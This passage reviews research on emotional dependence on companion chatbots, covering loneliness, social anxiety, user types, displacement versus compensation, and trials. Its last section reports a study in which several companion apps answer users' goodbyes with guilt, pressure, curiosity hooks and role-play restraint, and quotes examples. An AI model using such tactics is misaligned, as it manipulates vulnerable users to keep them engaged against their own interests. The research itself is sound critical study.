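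Good friends seemed to protect socially anxious people only a little from relying on a chatbot. Each extra point of social anxiety went with about 0.56 points more dependence among people who felt poorly supported and 0.42 among those who felt well supported. Allowing for this difference explained less than 1% more of the variation in dependence. Perhaps fear of judgement matters more than a shortage of company, since people who are afraid to call a sympathetic friend get limited help from having one.

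Once the researchers accounted for social anxiety, relying on chatbots was only weakly linked to lower resilience (standardised coefficient −0.13). Shen, Liu and Yan also cite a four-week study in which people's social anxiety fell while they used a social chatbot. Socially anxious people may therefore rely on chatbots more without being worse off for it.

### Anxious attachment and low self-esteem

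People with an anxious attachment style worry that those they love will leave them and need a lot of reassurance. A partner may get tired of being asked "Are you cross with me?" repeatedly, but a companion chatbot will answer patiently every time. If the reassurance soon wears off, the user has a reason to keep coming back.

In the survey by Liu, Shih and colleagues, anxious attachment was weakly related to dependence, with an estimated correlation of about 0.2. But it strengthened the link between met needs and dependence by almost exactly as much as loneliness did. Lonelier people also tended to be more anxiously attached (estimated correlation 0.62), so the two results don't separately confirm each other. The researchers described this analysis as exploratory.

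Low self-esteem might work in a similar way, since someone who expects criticism may be drawn to a chatbot that praises them, but the evidence for this is thinner. In one study, *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 adults, nearly all in the United States, who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. They used a computer program to sort people with similar answers into seven types. One type had notably low self-esteem and often went to chatbots for emotional support, but showed about average problematic use.

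### Seven types of user

| Type | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | Low | Below average | Outgoing, with strong social networks |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | Below average | High | Long sessions and strong feelings for the chatbot, with adequate social lives |
| Lonely light users | 15% | High | About average | Low self-esteem and a tendency to worry |
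| Lonely moderate users | 14% | High | High | Little socialising and a preference for chatbots over people |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | Low | Lowest | Sceptical of AI; practical use |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | High | About average | Low trust in people; short sessions |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | Average | Below average | Brief, casual chats |

The fulfilled dependent users and the lonely moderate users both scored high on problematic use, but the fulfilled users were not lonely and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. Their high scores may reflect enthusiasm rather than a problem, or they may have a problem that has not yet affected their social lives.

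The seven types are only approximate. They scored −0.04 on a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1. This means that people were, on average, slightly closer to a neighbouring type than to their own. Another sample could easily produce a different set of types.

The same survey gives firmer results about what correlates with loneliness. People who chatted for longer were very slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10), but this link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other differences between users. Neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, had the strongest link with loneliness (0.36), followed by having a small social network (0.32) and problematic use (0.17). Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes suggest that long sessions matter mainly when they lead to problematic use. But loneliness could equally lead to problematic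 use, which then leads to longer sessions.

### Few human ties

People with few friends or relatives have fewer people to turn to with a problem, whether or not they feel lonely. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) studied this among 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou, China. Of these, 168 had used AI for company, reassurance or sharing their feelings in the previous three months, mostly through the general assistant Doubao.

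The users had fewer human ties than the non-users but were less lonely. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, the users averaged 5.0 and the non-users averaged 5.9. After the researchers adjusted for age, health, income, bereavement and other circumstances, the gap in loneliness was widest among people with few ties.

| Strength of human ties | Non-users' loneliness | Users' loneliness | Difference |
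|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (lower quartile) | 6.7 | 5.1 | −1.6 |
| Middle (median) | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Strong (upper quartile) | 5.3 | 4.7 | −0.7 |

One possible explanation is that the users were getting attention from the relatives who helped them operate the app. About a quarter of users did have help, but the difference between people with weak and strong ties remained when the researchers left those users out. The users were also better educated and more confident with smartphones than non-users. The researchers adjusted for both, but couldn't adjust for how lonely people had been before they started. Someone who tried a chatbot, felt worse and gave up more than three months earlier would count as a non-user.

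Among users, each extra point on a five-point dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. A two-point difference in dependence therefore corresponded to a 1.5-point difference in loneliness, which is larger than the average gap between users and non-users. How often people chatted had no clear link with loneliness. The dependence scale covered distress when the AI was unavailable and difficulty limiting conversations, so it is close to what emotional dependence means here. However, the researchers wrote the questions themselves and have not fully validated them.

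Users with fewer human ties also tended to be more dependent (a correlation of −0.30). A widow with nobody else to talk to might be less lonely with a chatbot than without one, but also more likely to depend on it.

### Stated and actual use of Character.AI

The best-known evidence that companion chatbots may be bad for people with few social ties comes from a Stanford University study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories containing 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. Language models summarised and classified the chats.

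The researchers measured companionship in three ways and got very different results. When people had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one companionship-oriented conversation.

People may not realise how much company they get from a chatbot, or may be embarrassed to say so. But the last figure also includes anyone with a single qualifying session, and donors shared about 20 sessions each on average. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of sessions, and someone writing a love story with a character may think of it as entertainment.

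All three measures were associated with lower well-being when the researchers held intensity of use constant. The coefficient for naming companionship as the main reason for use was −0.48, about the same as for being single (−0.47). The coefficients for the other two measures were −0.32 and −0.27.

Part of this link may come from how the researchers measured well-being. Their six questions covered loneliness, social support and belonging as well as life satisfaction and mood. Someone who wants company because they lack it will score lower on several of these even before they start using a chatbot.

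Overall, more intense chatbot use was associated with higher well-being in the survey. The intensity questions covered users' pride in using chatbots and how much chatbots were part of their daily routines, so they partly measured enthusiasm. But among people who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, more intense use was associated with lower well-being than one would otherwise expect.

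### Confiding a great deal

The link between companionship and low well-being was also stronger among people who were more willing to confide in their chatbot. This is surprising because confiding in other people usually goes with closeness and better well-being. According to Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, the researchers suggest that a chatbot can't share its own life in return and may respond badly to a person in distress.

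People in distress also probably have more to confide. Of the conversations with the most disclosure, 61% included emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 18% substance use. One user described being called "bad" by foster parents and asked the chatbot to be a "pretend parent". People with such histories would probably have low well-being even if they didn't use Character.AI.

The result also depends on how the researchers defined companionship. It appeared when they compared the 11.8% who named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, roughly 130 people, with everyone else. When they used people's own descriptions of the relationship, the effect of confiding was much smaller and not statistically significant.

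### The claim about users with few ties

According to Stanford's article, users with limited social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The study could not show this because it did not compare users' loneliness before and after a chat.

People with smaller networks were only slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason. Together, all the characteristics in that analysis, including age, gender and relationship status, explained about 3% of the differences in who chose it. Single people were a little less likely to choose it than people in relationships.

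People with few social ties tended to have lower well-being, and so did people who sought companionship from chatbots. People in both groups therefore tended to do worse than people in only one. But the researchers found no sign that the link between seeking companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people with few ties than among people with many. The data fitted a model with no such difference about 6.5 times better than a model with one, and a further test ruled out all but a very small difference.

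The study did find that the link between well-being and overall intensity of use varied with the size of people's social networks. Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible warning, because having many friends was associated with a smaller advantage in well-being among heavy users. The same result also means that intense use had a stronger positive link with well-being among people with few friends. The coefficient was about 0.36 for people one standard deviation below the average network size and 0.14 for people one standard deviation above it.

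None of this shows how chatbots affect people over time. The later, year-long study by Zhang and colleagues is better suited to that question.

### Youth

Teenagers are still learning how to argue, apologise and tell when a friend has had enough. According to an article on Disabled World, researchers think chatbots might interfere with this if young people take difficult conversations to them and miss the practice. Young participants mentioned seeking a chatbot's approval after quarrels with a partner, and asking AI instead of a classmate for homework help. The researchers also think young people might get used to instant replies and constant agreement, and come to expect the same from people.

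Young people may also be "less equipped to recognise the limitations or commercial incentives behind these systems", according to Liu Nan of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, quoted in SmarterArticles.

These concerns are reasonable, but there is little evidence about whether youth itself raises the risk of dependence. The studies of loneliness, social anxiety and human ties described above covered only adults. Among the British adults whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed before their trial, younger people were more likely to have used AI for company or support. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 30-year-old had roughly 1.5 times the odds of a 50-year-old. This doesn't show who becomes dependent on chatbots. Dependence also occurs among older people. Those in Guangzhou who used AI for company averaged 2.7 on the five-point dependence scale.

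### Whether some people are more sensitive to companions

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a chatbot and a topic. This let them separate a person's general desire to use AI from their reaction to a companion's warmth, which a survey can't do. In the first version of their paper, they report which participants responded most.

People who were lonelier or had fewer social ties at the start found the chatbots less engaging, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of worse social health. Yet for each standard deviation, they also rated themselves about 3 points more likely to want AI companionship in future. This resembles the gap between liking something and wanting it, although it is a difference between people, not a change within one person.

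Existing habits mattered much more. People who already used AI heavily scored 11 points higher on both reliance and separation distress than those who rarely or never used it, and 20 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. People who had been enthusiastic about warm, sociable AI before the trial differed from sceptics even more on many measures, often by over 15 points. Religious participants scored 6 to 7 points higher than secular ones on reliance and separation distress. Participants from ethnic minorities scored about 7 points higher than white participants on reliance and 8 points higher on wanting AI companionship. The paper does not establish why these groups differed.

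The researchers then tested whether any of these groups responded more strongly to the combination of a warm chatbot and personal conversations. They ran 104 tests and corrected for multiple testing, since about five would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance alone. After the correction, none of the results was significant.

Heavy AI users were more attached to their chatbot, even when it was emotionally cool and discussed policy. A companion's warmth did not have a detectably larger effect on them than on anyone else. The same was true of lonely people. This is the best evidence against the idea that companion features affect vulnerable people more strongly, but it isn't conclusive. Detecting a difference in an effect between groups takes roughly four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size in everyone. The trial also studied the general population,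 so it probably included few people in a severe crisis.

A chatbot that affects all users equally can still harm some more than others. If a warm chatbot raises everyone's separation distress by six points, that may be enough to cause a serious problem for someone who was already struggling, but make no practical difference to someone with a full life.

### Could companions widen social inequality?

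In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), Singapore-based researchers Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that companion chatbots could leave people with little human support even further behind. According to SmarterArticles, the paper proposes a framework based on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

In their account, people with strong relationships use a companion as a supplement. A woman might use it to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with her sister. People without such relationships use the companion as a substitute, get less practice with people and gradually lose social skills, which makes human company harder to find. They call this a "rich-get-richer" pattern. They add that serious harm is most likely when several protections fail together, as when a lonely person has no access to mental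 health care and uses an app that nobody regulates as a health product.

The internet raised the same worry. In 1998, Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that new internet users became slightly lonelier and more depressed. A follow-up published in 2002 found that these effects had largely faded. In a second sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. Unlike a 1990s chat room, a companion chatbot doesn't put a lonely user in touch with other people.

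Uğuz (2026) argues in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* that companion apps rely on engagement, so their best customers may be the people who attach most easily, including children, the bereaved and those with psychological disorders. Uğuz calls this a new kind of discrimination, in which a company profits from people's emotional vulnerability instead of excluding them. The argument is most convincing for apps that sell adverts, though subscription apps also gain from users who struggle to cancel.

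So far, the evidence for a widening gap is weak, and some of it suggests a narrowing one. Among the older people in Guangzhou who did not use AI for company, those with weak ties scored 1.3 points higher for loneliness than those with strong ties. Among the users, the gap was 0.4 points. If chatbots caused the smaller gap, they made loneliness more equal. The Japanese survey also suggests that lonely people may benefit most.

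These surveys measured how people felt at one moment, while the argument is about skills and friendships that weaken over years. A companion chatbot could make an isolated man less lonely this winter but also less likely to join the choir where he would have met people. To test the argument, researchers would need to give companion chatbots to a random selection of both isolated and well-connected people, then track their friendships and loneliness long enough to see whether the gap between the two groups widened.

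## Whether chatbots take the place of human company

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening has replaced some human company if they used to spend that hour with a friend, but not if they used to spend it watching television. Researchers have three main hypotheses about how chatbots affect people's relationships.

### Displacement, compensation and practice

According to the displacement hypothesis, chatbots take the place of human company. In the simplest version, users spend time with a chatbot that they would otherwise spend with people. In another, they become less close to people. For example, a woman might see her friends as often as before but stop telling them anything important. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a companion chatbot's constant availability could make the give and take of friendship seem like hard work.

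According to the compensation hypothesis, people turn to chatbots because they already lack human company. A widower, for example, might talk to a chatbot in the evening because nobody else is in the house. He would otherwise have spent that time alone, so the chatbot doesn't replace time with other people.

According to the practice hypothesis, chatbots help people socialise. A shy student might use one to try out several ways of inviting a classmate for coffee, and then send the invitation.

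| Hypothesis | Who starts using a chatbot | Human contact after they start | Human contact if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Anyone | Falls | Recovers |
| Compensation | Mainly lonely or isolated people | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Practice | Mainly people who find socialising hard | Rises | Stays up if the skills last |

More than one of these explanations can be true, even of the same person. A man might start chatting because he is lonely and use the chatbot to rehearse a phone call to his brother. A year later, he might call his brother less often because the chatbot is easier to talk to. Evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots therefore supports compensation without counting against displacement.

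### Whether loneliness comes first

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all four.

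Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months, including asking for advice on life decisions, chatting regularly or seeking company. In each survey, 26% to 30% of people reported some social use, and the average amount did not change significantly over the year.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others and with a broader measure of social connection. On both measures, people who felt lonelier in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. This supports compensation better than a one-off survey can, because the loneliness came before the increase in use.

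A break-up did not have the same effect. People tended to feel less socially connected four months after a break-up, but they did not use chatbots more. Perhaps too few people went through a break-up to detect an increase, or people who have just broken up may turn to their friends first.

People who use companion apps because they are lonely often have other motives too. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, interviewed 15 users of these apps, many of whom had started out of curiosity or because friends used one. One woman tried the apps after hearing her friends talk about them, and kept using them partly for fun and partly because the characters helped her cope with loneliness.

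### Whether users become lonelier

If people use chatbots to compensate for a lack of human company, the chatbots should leave them no lonelier than before, and perhaps slightly less lonely. Folk and Dunn found that when people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later, but they did not score significantly lower on social connection.

Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Social connection is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, and she would not expect a few months of chatbot use to change it. Feelings of isolation change more easily. For example, a woman with a close family who spends the winter confiding mostly in a chatbot might say in spring that she has felt cut off lately, but still agree that there are people she is close to.

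The link with emotional isolation could also be due to chance. The researchers tested two outcomes and found an effect of chatbot use on only one, which they had measured with a single question. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

The link between loneliness and chatbot use is small, if it is real. Folk told 404 Media that the effects in the two directions were about the same size (*Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). He warned against calling the result a "spiral" because something else in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and more drawn to chatbots.

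Folk thinks the result fits displacement, in which people talk to AI when talking to a person would have been more rewarding. But the surveys measured how isolated and connected people felt, not how much time they spent with others.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues looked for changes in loneliness in Reddit posts. They identified active Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They did the same for people who posted about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and for general Reddit users who had not posted about AI assistants.

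This is a quasi-experiment, in which researchers try to imitate a randomised trial with data from people who made their own choices. To match the groups, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, given their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of poor mental health. They then compared people with similar scores, leaving 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 voice-assistant users and 6,770 general users.

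They also used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. For example, if the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% to 5% among Replika users and from 4% to 4.5% in a comparison group, the estimated effect of Replika would be an increase of half a percentage point. This removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, such as the time of year.

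Software trained on posts from a forum for lonely people classified posts by whether they expressed loneliness. Posts classified as lonely became 106% and 63% more common among Replika users relative to the two comparison groups, but these differences were small, at 0.19 and 0.14 standard deviations. Posts suggesting suicidal thoughts also became more common relative to both groups, by 28% and 38%, and these differences were similarly small.

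The Replika users' loneliness barely changed. The gap opened because loneliness fell in the comparison groups, and the matching may have caused part of that fall. Matching meant picking comparison users who had recently sounded just as lonely as the Replika users. Some of them had probably just had an unusually bad year and would have sounded more cheerful the next year anyway. If the Replika users were lonely in most years, a gap would appear even if Replika had no effect.

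The study has two further problems. A person's first post in a Replika forum may have come months after they downloaded the app, or when a change to their companion upset them. And because the researchers collected people's entire Reddit histories, the loneliness score probably included posts about Replika. Someone who wrote that they had been lonely until they met their Replika might have raised the score.

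The Reddit data also include how often users replied to others relative to starting their own posts, a rough measure of contact with other people. This ratio fell by 18% among Replika users compared with voice-assistant users but rose by 9% compared with general users. If Replika had made people withdraw from others online, the ratio should have fallen relative to both groups.

### Whether users spend less time with people

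In the second survey of their year-long study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues asked the 439 people who returned how much time they had spent with others in person each day over the past week. The answers ranged from less than ten minutes to more than three hours.

Their case for displacement has two steps. People who used chatbots more intensely spent less time with others (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through time with people:

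−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If chatbot use did reduce time with people, and this reduced well-being, someone one standard deviation above the average in chatbot use would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, or roughly 0.03 points on the study's seven-point scale. The plausible range is −0.05 to −0.01, so the link is probably not zero, but even −0.05 would be small.

The paper's coefficients don't support the claim in its abstract that less time with people "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. After the researchers accounted for time with people, a link of −0.06 remained, more than twice as large as the indirect effect. The remaining link was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't mean it is zero. If both estimates are taken at face value, time with people explains a little under a third of the total link.

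The order of events is a bigger problem. The −0.17 comes from the second survey alone, so it fits compensation as well as displacement.

The calculation linking chatbot use to time with people also did not adjust for well-being at the start of the study. People who were already unhappy may have both chatted more and gone out less.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between how intensely people used chatbots at the start of the study and their well-being a year later (−0.03, with a plausible range from −0.13 to 0.06), after accounting for later use and earlier well-being. People who used chatbots intensely at first tended to keep doing so, and more intense later use was associated with lower well-being. But the researchers measured later use and later well-being at the same time, so this association does not show which came first.

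The researchers tried to get around this by simulating how much people might have used chatbots between the surveys. The link with lower well-being persisted, but it weakened as the simulated use moved closer to what people had reported at the start. This would happen if recent use matters most, or if people chat more when they feel low.

About 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey. Most of them had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so their absence may have had nothing to do with chatbots. Those who returned tended to have used chatbots less intensely at the start and to have had lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for anything they had not measured. If people whose social lives had improved were less likely to return, the results would be too negative.

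So far, randomised trials have not found that chatbots reduce contact with people. Neither the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano nor the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues found a significant effect on people's social lives. For a time, the Replika group wanted company more than the group that played word games. If chatbots satisfied people's desire for company, that desire should have weakened.

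But both trials required only five or ten minutes of chatting a day, which most people can fit in without cancelling other plans. The trials are therefore poor evidence about someone who chats for three hours every night.

### Going without AI

Another way to test for displacement is to take AI away and see whether people's social lives recover. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned people to stop using AI for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, though the effect was small (β = −0.10).

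The paper concludes that giving up AI also increased social interaction, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference in time spent socialising did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.077). If giving up AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

The experiment covered AI use in general, not just companionship. The researchers suggest that AI assistants displace human contact partly by giving people help they would otherwise ask someone for. A new employee who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague how to book a day off misses the conversation that might have followed. People could lose human contact this way without ever treating a chatbot as a friend.

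In earlier experiments, people who gave up social media also spent more time socialising offline and felt somewhat better. But participants in all such experiments know what they have given up. Someone who has agreed to two weeks without AI may make a point of seeing friends or may expect to feel more connected. Comparing people who stop for 14 days with people who stop for one day reduces this problem, because both groups agreed to stop, but doesn't remove it.

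The experiment is the most direct evidence for displacement so far. It can't show whether people who give up a companion chatbot would turn to friends or spend the time alone, because most people use AI mainly for things other than companionship.

### A chatbot compared with a classmate

How much displacement matters depends on what people lose when a chatbot replaces a person. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), tested this in an experiment with colleagues including Folk and Dunn. It appears in her thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), and in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*.

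The team recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and behave like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence about their day in a journal. The researchers registered their plans in advance and measured loneliness with a standard questionnaire before and after the two weeks.

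| Daily task | Change in loneliness over two weeks |
|---|---|
| Texting another new student | Down about 9% |
| Texting the supportive chatbot | Down about 2% |
| Writing one sentence in a journal | Down about 2% |

Only the students who texted a person were significantly less lonely after two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, which fits the short-term relief that other experiments have found.

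Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day, so a lack of warmth or conversation doesn't explain the result. But the students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can look after someone else, which they have no real chance to do with a chatbot. The researchers did not vary this directly, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

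Whatever the quality of the messages, a classmate can also invite someone to a study group or a campus event, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end, while very few in the chatbot group kept chatting. Part of the benefit may have come from the prospect of a new friend.

The human pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which gave them an advantage. Most of the students were not very lonely, so the result may not apply to people who are. Dunn thinks a companion chatbot might do more for isolated older people, who have fewer chances than students to meet anyone.

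With about 100 students in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the researchers may have missed a small advantage of the chatbot over the journal. They also stress that their experiment does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

The result suggests that a chatbot can't fully make up for missing company, at least among new students. It is only indirect evidence about displacement, because the researchers assigned each student's partner and did not track whether those with a chatbot saw less of other people. But a student who chats with an AI on an evening when she would otherwise have texted a classmate probably loses something by it.

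Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. For someone with no classmate to text, chatting with a bot should be compared with spending the evening alone. Li's experiment makes that comparison only roughly, through the journal group.

### Practising on a chatbot

Another 2026 study, by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, offers the clearest support for the practice hypothesis. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them used AI to prepare, and the other half talked to AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

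In this study, rehearsing with a chatbot did not lead to disappointment, although chatbots tend to be more agreeable than people. People who had practised did not rate the real conversation differently, even when it went differently from the rehearsal. Dunn thinks rehearsal mainly helps people work out how to start.

Some companion users do this on their own initiative. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues interviewed a man whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out. He found a fictional character who resembled her and tried out what he wanted to say, which he said helped him "to get my thoughts in order".

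In the same interviews, other users said they had withdrawn from people. They found their companion so easy to talk to that going back to people felt demanding by comparison. Some also reached out less because they feared what others would think of their companion. The researchers recruited only current users, so they did not hear from people who had given up their companion, whether because it was driving their friends away or because they no longer needed it.

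A chatbot's advice is also of limited use to someone who has nobody to practise it with. One man said his companion chatbot told him to look for more people to talk to, "but then there was no one with me".

Rehearsing one conversation is very different from having a companion for months. The person in Maheshka, Folk and Dunn's study had a particular person they wanted to talk to, and a reason to stop using the chatbot once they were ready. Someone who chats with a companion every evening about their day may get no practice at the harder parts of friendship, such as listening when they are tired or making up after an argument. The students who texted Sam did not become less lonely than those who kept a journal, which may suggest that ordinary chatting doesn't improve people's social lives. But two weeks may have been too short for any improvement to show, and Sam was not designed to teach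 social skills.

### Weighing the three hypotheses

Compensation is the best-supported explanation for why people start using companion chatbots. Loneliness came before heavier use on both of Folk and Dunn's measures, and the older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company had fewer human ties than those who did not. Compensation is a less convincing explanation for what happens next, because the relief chatbots provide seems to fade quickly.

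It is plausible that chatbots displace human company, but the evidence is mixed. The year-long studies suggest this but don't establish what came first, and the trials that gave people a chatbot found no loss of human contact. The experiment in which people gave up AI found less loneliness, but it covered all kinds of AI use. Together, these results could fit either a modest effect among heavy users or no effect from companion chatbots in particular.

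Using a chatbot to practice for a particular conversation works, but there is no good evidence yet that ordinary companionship with one has the same benefit.

How much human company chatbots displace probably differs between people. A student surrounded by possible friends can lose more of it to an hour of chatting than someone who has none. This would help explain why the average effects across all users are small.

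### A study that could decide between them

To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different levels of chatbot use and record their contact with other people before, during and after the change. None of the studies so far has done this with regular users of companion chatbots over several months.

One such trial could recruit people who already talk to a companion most days and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would carry on as usual, the second would stop for two months, and the third would switch to a version that helps them plan and rehearse contact with people. If those who stopped began seeing more of their friends, displacement would be the best explanation. If they saw no more of anyone and felt lonelier, the companion had been making up for a lack of company. If the third group saw more people than the first, practice can work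 for companion users too.

A second trial could recruit lonely people who have never used a companion chatbot and give each of them a chatbot, a human texting partner or a daily puzzle. This would show whether using a chatbot changes how often they see other people, which Li did not report.

Asking people how sociable they were last week is not a very accurate way to measure contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes studies in which participants carried a device that recorded snatches of sound through the day, which let researchers estimate how much they talked. Diaries could show whether time with a chatbot replaced time with friends or time watching television. Researchers could also ask participants' friends whether the friendship felt as close as before. Zhang and colleagues note that if a user withdraws, the people around them also lose company, and a survey of users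 alone would miss this.

Studies of chatbot users need a comparison group because people were already talking less before modern companion chatbots existed. Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague reanalysed recordings from more than 2,000 people and found that the number of words spoken per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, or 28% in total. Researchers who followed only chatbot users could mistake a continuing decline for an effect of the chatbot.

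The trial would also need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in the experiment on giving up AI. Measuring the same people repeatedly would somewhat reduce the number of people needed.

Asking dependent users to stop raises an ethical problem, because some would find it very distressing. Researchers could instead offer a randomly chosen half of the users a small payment for cutting down, which they could decline. They would then compare everyone who received the offer, including those who declined, with everyone who did not. This would be gentler, but it would need even more participants, and the users most attached to their companions would probably be the least likely to accept.

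## How apps and their training keep users from leaving

The time a companion chatbot takes from the rest of someone's life depends partly on how easily they can end a conversation. Many people say goodbye to the chatbot as they would to a friend, and several popular apps often reply with a plea or a tease that makes it harder to leave. A chatbot can learn these replies without anyone at the company writing them, if the company trains it to please users or keep them talking.

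### Goodbyes in six apps

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting phrases, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". The phrases appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% with each of two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and more than half of the longest did. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave, especially when the user is heavily involved.

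The researchers then tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app. They held 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic, identifying six.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
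|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Curiosity hook, or "fear of missing out" | Mentioning a new selfie and asking if the user wants to see it | 16% |
| Restraint | Grabbing the user's arm in role-play and saying "No, you're not going" | 13% |
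| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not sent it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Of the 1,000 replies from the five companion apps other than Flourish, 374 (37%) were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. Flourish produced none in 200 conversations. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025) that the overall figure was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated".

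The apps sent these replies after only four exchanges, so a long relationship was not necessary to produce them. But the figure comes from tests with a simulated user, and real users may say goodbye differently. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Users create many of the characters on such apps, so a reply may reflect a character's description, such as "jealous vampire boyfriend", rather than anything the company wrote. The company still decides which characters to promote and which replies to allow.

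Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to try to keep users from leaving. It focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. One app isn't enough to tell which of its differences from the others explains its behavior.

### What happens when a companion clings

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion running on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They did not know they would be paid extra for staying.

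| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Seconds spent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Leaving hurts the companion | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

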